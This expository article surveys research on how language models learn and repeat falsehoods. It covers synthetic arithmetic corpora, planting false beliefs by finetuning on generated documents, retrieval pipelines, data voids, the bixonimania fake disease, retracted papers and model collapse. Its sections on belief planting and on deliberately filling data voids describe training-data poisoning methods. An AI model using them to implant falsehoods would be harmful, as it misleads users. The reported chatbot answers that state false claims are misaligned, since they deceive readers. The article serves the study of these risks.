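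Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table gives results for four model sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

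| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats the wrong one | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test suggests that the correct solution has an advantage of 37 points over chance, but its share is only 9 points above the neutral 50 percent. A second corpus with a different generator gave almost the same share, 59.4 percent. When the errors followed one false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. The shares slightly below 50 percent don't show a preference for falsehood, because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's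 share at 86 million parameters was 49.3 percent.

The very low shares of the smallest models are also partly an artifact of the measure. Small models spread some probability over strings that never occur in the corpus, and the measure counts these strings as errors. In a related experiment with no false solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters still gave the correct solution only 64.1 percent of the probability, compared with 99.7 percent for the 86-million-parameter model. Counting these strings as errors could hide a small preference for truth in the smaller models.

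A model that always outputs its most probable solution will be right if the probability it gives to wrong solutions is spread thinly enough among them, even when the correct solution has a small share of the total. When models with 86 million parameters always picked the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained with one false rule. So scattered errors do less damage than a shared one even when the model has only a small preference for truth, as they also do when we count votes among texts.

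Krestnikov also varied how often each kind of solution appeared. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent followed it, the model did so in 90 percent of pairs. When the errors were random instead, with four different ones for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20 percent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent. That probability still fell as errors increased.

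### Predictable errors and withdrawn claims

Krestnikov first proposed that models favor truth because a true system has a shorter description. On this view, a model can compress correct arithmetic into a few rules but has to memorize random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule would be as easy to compress as the true one, so the model would retain it. This explanation fits the main result, but Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims based on two experiments designed to test it further.

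In the first experiment, the wrong solutions came from one, two or more false rules, chosen at random for each problem. Moving from one rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48 percent. The win rate rose because the second false rule split the probability of error between two wrong solutions.

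The second experiment used a single rule that added an offset from a table to the result of a multiplication. If description length mattered, a longer table should have made the rule harder to learn and strengthened the correct answer. As the table grew from one offset to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent against every wrong answer the rule could produce. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than a mechanism he has measured. He also withdraws earlier claims that consistent errors beat the truth and that the preference for truth appears at every size.

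The one-offset version is an exception to the main result and shows that a model can favor the truth over a consistent error. Its false rule was consistent, but models of every size gave the correct solution more than half of the probability, including 62.6 percent at 3.5 million parameters. Unlike the other false rules, it corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

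Whether the model can predict the error seems to be what matters. In another experiment, the correct solution always competed with the same set of possible wrong ones, but the way the corpus chose among them varied. For models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent when the choice was random, and 43.1 to 44.7 percent when the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. Even in the second case, the correct solution outweighed the chosen wrong one by about 65 to 35 in the model where Krestnikov made the comparison with four runs. The lower share might also mean that the model was less sure of the right answer, and the saved results can't separate the two explanations.

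Krestnikov repeated the comparison on paragraphs from Wikipedia. When he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. So models didn't favor the truth over consistent errors in natural text either. The results for random replacements can't be interpreted the same way, because there are too many possible false paragraphs to add up.

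All these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. Each of the largest models was trained from only two random starts and processed less than half of its training set. The corpora are also more balanced than real text, where a false statement may conflict with thousands of true ones. A false multiplication rule can be consistent by itself, whereas a claim that Paris is in Japan conflicts with maps, train timetables and histories of France. But a false claim about who invented the toaster conflicts with almost no other text, so it may be more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than a random error.

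### Planting a falsehood in a large model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much larger models, mainly Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They planted false claims in models that had already learned the true ones. They measured a model's "belief" in a claim by testing whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for known truths.

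To plant the claim that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, researchers had a language model write news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that presented the claim as fact. They then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models trained this way used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and used planted claims in estimates several steps removed from the original subject.

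When the researchers told the trained model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to reason from first principles, it gave up the planted claims only slightly more often. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out contradictions, but the trained model usually kept its position and sometimes argued back. Longer reasoning didn't help either. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned that 350 °F was common advice, but its answer was still the planted 450 °F.

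These warnings show the weakness of asking a model to check its own memory. If thousands of documents have changed what the model treats as plausible, it uses the same changed memory to judge their claims. Because the warnings came after the model had learned the claim, they don't show what would happen if the false documents themselves had carried labels.

Some falsehoods were harder to plant than others. Slocum and colleagues tried 24 claims, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious scientific errors. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Plausible claims, such as a golfer having turned down an offer in 2022, held up much better. A model's other knowledge therefore protects it somewhat, mainly against claims that conflict with much of that knowledge,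 but real errors that last are more often plausible.

Simply prompting the model with the false claim also changed its behavior, but the effect usually disappeared when the researchers challenged the model. Training worked better, and the variety of the documents was an important reason. This is worrying because errors in human writing also reach models in many forms. For example, hundreds of papers by different authors repeated the exaggerated reading of Porter and Jick's letter.

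### From a false answer to a false decision

A model that gives a false answer may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* by training eight models, of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained matching models on the same texts with the true capitals.

The models then played a guessing game. A board shows the true capital, the planted one and six other cities. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. A rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, and it can correct any single wrong answer. The rule never changes, so a different pick must come from different answers.

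After training on 1,000 false statements for each country, the models favored the planted capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. But the game ended with that city in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of cases, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. The falsehood therefore influenced the models much less than their direct answers suggested. This training changed the models less deeply than the cake experiment did, perhaps because it used short statements of one fact instead of varied documents that work through a fact's consequences.

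The planted falsehood also caused other errors. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, choices of the planted capital rose by 10.3 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1 to 61.7 percent. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may pick a third city. Counting only the Berlin answers would therefore underestimate the damage.

A correct direct answer did not guarantee a correct decision either. After 500 false statements for each country, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice changed from the true capital to the planted one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards. In the 15 cases, the model's preference for the truth had nearly disappeared without reversing, which a test that records only the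 winning answer cannot detect.

### The arson story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting them.

The experiment compared a model trained three times on the false posts with models trained on corrected posts or neutral text. The models then wrote summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search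 for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story.

To find out whether models learned that story from the number in the posts or from the wording, Tian and Rizoiu varied the two separately. Models trained on passages that said "arrests for arson" made claims about arson arrests in 58.3 percent of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7 percent when they gave 183. Models trained on passages that described charges never made such claims, even when the number was wrong. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 12 answers, but the wording made a difference in all three training runs. Checking the figures in an article would therefore not be enough to stop a model from learning its false account.

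As training went on, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 charges fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but decisions that depended on the figure did not improve. When Tian and Rizoiu compared the reported number of charges with thresholds of 50 and 100, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because the models had replaced 183 with other inflated numbers. The false posts were not the only cause, since models trained on neutral text produced 68 wrong outcomes and those trained on corrected posts produced 48.

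Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models that had learned false capitals. Further training on unrelated text did not help. In one study, the number of responses that named the planted city in their opening rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true capitals worked much better for direct questions, where the models ranked the right answer higher in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons. But in a study where false statements had replaced the true ones, accuracy in the game after correction was 10.8 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. Models first trained on true statements reached 88.4 percent after the same correction.

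The corrected models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, but they answered the yes-or-no questions almost at random, even when the true and false capitals gave the same answer. The two rounds of training seem to have damaged the models' ability to use the fact rather than left the old belief in place. This result comes from one small model and three runs. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model still got 82.7 percent of the boards right. Correction can therefore work fairly well, but checking the corrected answer doesn't show whether it has worked.

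### Do models represent truth internally?

Researchers use probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to test whether the model represents facts. They give the model statements known to be true or false and look for a pattern in the activity that separates the two. If the pattern also separates true from false statements on new subjects, the probe has detected something more general than a list of memorized facts.

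Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions and confirmed that they also worked on other sets of simple statements. This is evidence that models represent something related to truth, and not only links between words. However, a pattern that correlates with truth may not represent truth itself.

The probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, except for the most obvious errors. The internal signal had changed along with the answers, although the facts about cakes and golfers were still the same. A probe's result is therefore evidence of what a model treats as true. It gives us further reason to believe a claim only if we have other reasons to think the model's training text was right about the subject.

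In a stricter experiment, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They then trained new probes to tell true claims from false ones across all subjects, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about plausible earlier events. Some of the successes may have come from the style of the documents used to plant the claims, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Researchers can train such probes only on claims whose truth is already known.

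Internal signals are more promising for detecting fabrications than for detecting falsehoods inherited from the training text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activity, and its replies when asked about its confidence, help predict whether an answer is correct. When someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model's probability may be spread over many dates, and a system can use that uncertainty to withhold the answer. An inherited falsehood may produce no such uncertainty, because it appears in the training text many times.

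Further training can reduce a model's errors, but it can also make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning (training by reward), and matched less well afterward. In other work that Kalai and colleagues cite, training a model on new information at first reduced its fabrications and later increased them. To find out whether further training has helped, developers therefore have to measure separately whether the model repeats fewer misconceptions, whether it guesses less, and whether its confidence still matches its accuracy.

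## How searching at answer time passes on errors or corrects them

A model that learned the toaster story before July 2022 will keep naming Alan MacMasters as the inventor until its developers retrain it or connect it to a search engine. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents when someone asks a question and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those passages. Many chatbots now do this, as does Google's AI Overviews feature, which puts a summary above many search results and has 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Both corrections and new falsehoods can then reach answers soon after someone publishes them.

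### From the question to the citation

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a test of eleven chatbots on false claims, done for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. One claim was that eight million people in Taiwan had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search how many people signed the petition.

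1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, with words likely to bring back relevant pages. The question assumes that the petition exists, so the queries probably will too. The language also matters. When Lin and Blachez asked Mistral's chatbot in English whether millions had signed, it found no credible evidence of a petition. In Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.
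2. A search engine looks up the queries in its index, which its operators try to keep large and current. The index contains false pages as well as true ones, and some true ones are missing. For example, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, note that publishers could keep their pages out of the overviews.
3. A ranking program scores the pages for relevance, often along with signals of quality such as links. Many systems turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and compare them by their cosine, q·d / (|q| |d|), which is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. A headline about eight million signatures scores well whether or not anybody signed.
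4. The system keeps the few passages that seem to answer the question most directly, because longer inputs cost more. If a page has a warning in another paragraph, the model may never receive it.
5. The system puts the chosen passages into the model's input, where the aim is to give the model enough material for an answer. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes conventional systems as joining all the documents together, even if they contradict one another.
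6. The model writes a likely continuation of this combined text, in a style that its further training rewarded. It may add a detail that none of the passages contains, or turn "reportedly signed" into "signed".
7. The system attaches links so that readers can trace each sentence to a page. A link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim, or to one that contains it and is wrong.

Nobody counts signatures at any of these steps. The system comes closest to checking the claim when it favors reputable sites, which helps only if those sites have covered the subject.

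### Relevance, support and truth

Microsoft's Copilot answered the petition question by citing a December 2025 article on AmigoNews.net headlined "Taiwan Region Leader Lai Faces Impeachment Push After 8M Sign Petition". A cited answer like this raises three questions: whether the page is relevant to what the person asked, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether that sentence is true. The AmigoNews article is about the petition and reports eight million signatures, so it is relevant and supports the answer, but the answer is false. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, found that AmigoNews belongs to a network of thirteen fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees.

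A reader who clicks the link can check in a minute whether the article is relevant and supports the sentence. To check whether the sentence is true, the reader has to find out where AmigoNews got its figure, and the article may contain nothing that helps.

A sentence can also be true even if the source it cites doesn't support it. For weather searches, Google's overview takes temperatures from the company's own data feeds but cites forecast pages that change constantly. Xu and colleagues often found a different temperature on the cited page a few hours or days later, although the overview may have been right when Google produced it.

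### How often citations support the text

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed AI Overviews for 13.7 percent of the queries, and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. A language model split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

| How the cited pages relate to the claim | Share of claims |
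|---|---|
| They support it directly | 84.6% |
| They support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| They contradict one another about it | 1.4% |
| At least one contradicts it | 2.7% |
| None of them mentions it | 7.0% |

About 11 percent of the claims therefore lacked proper support. The average overview made 13 claims, including one or two without proper support, though 42 percent of overviews had no such claims. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

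The true rate could be lower, because the researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. The changing weather pages also inflate the rate. On the other hand, the method counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The automatic verdicts seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

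Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50 to 90 percent of statements lacked full support from their cited sources. Full support is a stricter standard, and the systems were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much citation has improved.

More credible sources would not stop overviews from misrepresenting them, because Xu and colleagues found that a cited site's credibility had little to do with how faithfully an overview represented it. The cited sites were fairly credible, averaging 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines ratings from experts and ordinary people, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of search results. But the top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, so people who read only those three would not get more credible sources from the overview.

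An answer can also mislead even when every sentence is true and has a good source. *Does the Citation Matter?* mentions an audit which found that the vast majority of overviews about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards. Checking each sentence against its source doesn't reveal what the answer should have included.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. Suppose two thousand accurate pages discuss biological laboratories in Ukraine, and there are three pages on which a propaganda network falsely accuses a named director of running a secret program in one of them. A question about Ukrainian laboratories will return mostly accurate pages, but a question about the director's program will return the three false ones, because reliable sources had no reason to write about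 a program that didn't exist.

Distinctive names make pages that repeat a false story easy to find. Lawfare describes false corruption stories from a campaign known as Storm-1516. Several chatbots repeated these stories as fact, citing Russian propaganda sites. The stories include names such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus. A search that combines such a name with the accusation will mainly find copies of the story.

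Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested how often this happens. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 thirteen questions about Russian disinformation. They put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 percent) cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, almost all in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered. Four of the 34 used the Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the others cast doubt on it, but about a third of those presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

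The researchers asked whether Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to absorb. They concluded that data voids explain the citations better, because grooming should have produced Pravda links for all kinds of questions. The two explanations overlap, though, because people can create data voids deliberately, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a false story does best to fill it with details that nobody else has written about.

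The NewsGuard audit suggests that there is a void in coverage of Taiwan. The eleven chatbots it tested repeated false pro-China claims in 35 percent of answers to ordinary questions about Taiwan, and in 20 percent of answers about Western countries. The rate was highest, 38 percent, for questions about Taiwan asked in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that few foreign outlets report Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to supply much of the text. They used only five claims in each group, so some of the difference may come from which claims they picked.

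A chatbot without search can decline to answer when it meets a void, but adding search seems to have made refusals much rarer. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits of ten leading chatbots, refusals fell from 31 percent of answers in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false answers rose from 18 to 35 percent. It attributes the change to web search. NewsGuard points out that if refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. The share of answers that debunked the false claim must therefore have risen from 51 to 65 percent, so correct and false answers both became more common as refusals disappeared.

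### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a data void by inventing a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. Chris Stokel-Walker reported this in *Nature* in April 2026, under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on that report and on an interview with Osmanovic Thunström, who wanted a clear example to show students how text travels through AI systems.

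In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about the disease and put two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work without peer review. The papers were obviously fake. *Bixonimania* (2024) lists as its lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, an invented person whose name means roughly "lying loser". The methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals", and funding is credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The lamps supposedly gave off blue light of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is green to red. According to Smithsonian magazine, at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

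The abstract of *Bixonimania* looks much more normal. It reports a randomized trial with fifty participants, a control group and a significant increase in pigmentation (p < 0.001). It mentions the odd wavelengths and skin types "Q and Z", which don't exist, but the word "made-up" appears only later in the paper. A system that picked the abstract as the most relevant passage would give the model the result without the plainest warnings.

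In April 2024 Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit. Some of these answers came from questions about discolored eyelids that didn't name the disease, so a person could have received the diagnosis without having heard of it.

The server posted this preprint on May 6, so it cannot have been the source of the April answers. The blog posts are a likelier source. The word was only weeks or months old, so the chatbots probably found it by searching the web rather than in their training text, though training may have contributed to later answers. The case shows that a few fake documents can be enough to put a false claim into chatbots' answers, but not how often this happens, because nobody has published how many questions the team asked.

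Some scientists also cited the preprints, apparently without reading them, and a journal has since retracted one of the papers that cited them. Before the retraction, a search for the disease could have returned that peer-reviewed article, which looks like a much better source than a preprint. The server withdrew the work of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on April 10, 2026, nearly two years after posting it, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". By then journalists had written about the experiment, and a search for bixonimania now finds their reports. The disease also has a Wikipedia article.

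### Why tests of chatbots disagree

Well-known propaganda is a very different case, because reporters and fact-checkers write about it while it spreads. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports on a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard and published in August 2026. NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines.

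One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the false premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages, or 15 percent, even though NPR's rule was generous to them. A page failed only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information, so a page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass.

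The search engines also produced 62 AI summaries. Most debunked the narrative, but they failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Since both chatbots and summaries write answers from search results, the format alone can't explain why the summaries did worse. Each company's choice of sources and model probably matters more. Google objected that the questions were rare, and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

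The British charity Full Fact described a less encouraging test the same month. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once shortly before publishing their article and again afterward. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Several of the 39 entries cover more than one model. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with NPR's.

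The timing probably explains much of the contrast. Full Fact first asked its questions before it had published its own corrections, while NPR asked about narratives that others had usually had time to debunk. Grok and one Gemini model at first accepted an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances or a false story about Katie Hopkins in Parliament, but later gave correct answers that cited Full Fact's articles. Five of the six errors after publication repeated old ones. The sixth was a new error, in which Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

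Images and videos also made Full Fact's test harder. About 27 of the 33 early errors concerned one or the other, such as a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window. A text search can find articles about a picture but can't by itself show where it was taken. OpenAI complained that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. Full Fact also used the companies' developer channels. Google said its models there were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them.

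NewsGuard's own audit, a month before NPR's article, found false claims in 24 percent of English answers and 33 percent of Mandarin ones. The audit included some older or less capable chatbots, but even the best performer, ChatGPT, gave false information 13 percent of the time, almost twice the average failure rate in NPR's test, so other differences between the tests must also contribute. Half of the claims NewsGuard tested were about Taiwan, and half of the questions behind these percentages were written as if by a user who already believed the claim and asked for more details.

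Research by Morgan Wack and others, which Abu-Fadel also reports, separates some of these influences. Models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 percent of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, so other coverage of those claims may explain part of the gap. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a more demanding test, in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly unless they received well-chosen evidence. These results suggest that chatbots handle false claims well mainly when someone has already written a good answer to them.

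### When the retrieved documents disagree

*ConflictRAG* gives the example of a person who asks how much vitamin D to take. The system retrieves a 2010 guideline that recommends 400 international units (IU) and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800. If the system only joins the two texts, the model's answer may use either recommendation, or mix them, without mentioning that the guidelines differ. Preferring the newer document is a sensible rule for guidelines, but it would have favored the bixonimania preprints over every older dermatology textbook.

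The source of a statement affects how much weight models give it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information attributed to different kinds of sources and measured how their answer probabilities changed. The models favored much the same kinds of sources, with more credible ones ahead of less credible ones. But repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could reverse this preference. A search system passes on only a few passages, so if copies of one false story take up four of five places, they can outweigh the single good source, although copies add almost no evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* also presents a method that reduces the effect of repetition while keeping the models' preference for credible sources.

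Attribution can also be false. If a model favors reputable names, forgers have a reason to use them. In NPR's test, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France that the magazine had not published. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

Some researchers want systems to measure how much sources disagree before writing an answer. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) estimates how strongly each passage supports each possible answer, then combines the estimates using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with uncertain evidence. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that the standard version of this method can go badly wrong when sources conflict. Suppose one passage gives 99 percent of its support to 400 IU and 1 percent to 500, while another gives 99 percent to 700 IU and 1 percent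 to 500. The standard rule multiplies the two passages' support for every pair of answers, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales what is left to 100 percent. The only pair that agrees is 500 with 500, which has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling raises this to 100 percent, so the combined result gives full support to 500 IU, even though each passage gave it only 1 percent.

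Hossain and colleagues turn unresolved conflict into uncertainty instead of discarding it. In this example, a simple rule like theirs would assign 99.99 percent of the weight to "unknown", much as Belnap's machine answers "both". The person would learn that the sources disagree. The rule would not help with the Taiwanese petition if all the retrieved pages supported the same false number.

### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

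A retracted paper can pass through all seven steps because it usually stays online and remains as relevant to the question as before. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of its 6,510 reports, about 30 for each paper, mentioned the retraction or the concerns. Yao and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers. These models are now old, and using a retracted article is not always a mistake, since an answer may discuss it to explain why the journal withdrew it.

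A model may fail to mention a retraction because it lacks the information or because nobody asked. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) examines this by directly asking models without web access whether an article has been retracted. A better prompt might bring out the information if the model has it; otherwise, the system has to look up the paper's status. This should be practical, since the OpenAlex database marked nearly all the retracted papers in Gracia's sample. Most systems could run the check between selecting a paper and giving it to the model.

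To encourage developers to do this, *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for systems that write scientific reports:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

A report that cites 20 papers to support its claims, one of them retracted, scores 0.95. It gets the same score whether the retracted paper supports a passing remark or the main conclusion. A report with no citations scores 1, because the formula then divides zero by one. The score also misses errors that retracted papers have already passed on to other papers. If a sound-looking review took its main figure from a retracted trial, a system that cites only the review loses no points.

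## What happens when machine-written text joins the record

People paste chatbot answers into essays, scientific papers and web pages. Search engines index those pages, other writers cite them, and developers collect them to train new models. Writers spread errors this way long before language models, as when newspapers copied an invented fact from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cited a newspaper. Models speed this up and add errors of their own. Whether the record becomes less accurate depends on how often rewriting introduces errors and how often somebody removes them.

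### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation shows how these two rates interact. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a forecast. Suppose the record is a fixed number of statements, and a share f of them is false. In each round, people and machines rewrite a share a of the statements, picked at random. They turn each true statement they rewrite into a false one with probability m, and correct each false one with probability c. The false share then changes by

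a × [m(1 − f) − c f]

New errors and corrections balance when m(1 − f) = c f, which gives f = m/(m + c). With m = 0.02 and c = 0.08, the false share settles at 20 percent. Below that level, there are enough true statements left to corrupt that new errors outnumber corrections. Above it, corrections outnumber new errors. Each round, the distance from the balance point is multiplied by 1 − a(m + c).

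| False share at the start | a | c | After 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 11.0% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 43.9% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 6.4% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | 14.1% | 42.5% | 65.2% | 100% |

The starting point doesn't affect the false share in the long run, and a affects only how fast the record reaches that level. Adding much more machine-written text would therefore bring the record to the same level sooner, unless it also changed m or c. It might well lower c, because editors and reviewers can check only so much. Either halving m or doubling c would lower the false share to about 11 percent.

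If c is zero, the false share keeps rising as long as writers make any mistakes, however careful they are. A writer who has only the record can sometimes replace a false statement with a true one found elsewhere in it, but needs a reason to prefer the true one. Ultimately, someone has to look at a patent, repeat a measurement or check a proof to supply that reason.

The calculation leaves out a lot. Real writers don't pick statements at random, and people correct famous errors more than obscure ones. The real record also grows, while the one in the calculation has a fixed size.

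### Model collapse

Most research on the loop concerns a different danger, called model collapse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarizes the best-known result, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. When they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the rare parts of the original data disappeared, and the models drifted toward a degenerate version of what they had first learned.

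Chance alone can erase rare material. Suppose that one text in a corpus of 1,000 mentions Frank Shailor's toaster patent. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, which replace the old ones. The probability that none of them mentions the patent is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a later model trained only on the new texts cannot learn about the patent. If ten of the original texts had mentioned it, the probability of losing it in one round would be only about 1 in 23,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows mathematically that, in simple settings with many samples, forgetting takes a long time.

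In this example the new texts replace the old ones, but publishing a web page doesn't delete earlier pages. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared the two arrangements. Models tended to collapse when each generation's output replaced the original data. Adding the output to all the earlier data avoided collapse in models of various sizes and designs.

They also analyzed a simplified case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the previous ones. Each generation introduces a new random error, and if new data replace the old, these errors add up without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the newest batch is only one of n, so its error has a weight of 1/n and its contribution to the expected squared error is proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations there are, so the expected squared error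 stays bounded.

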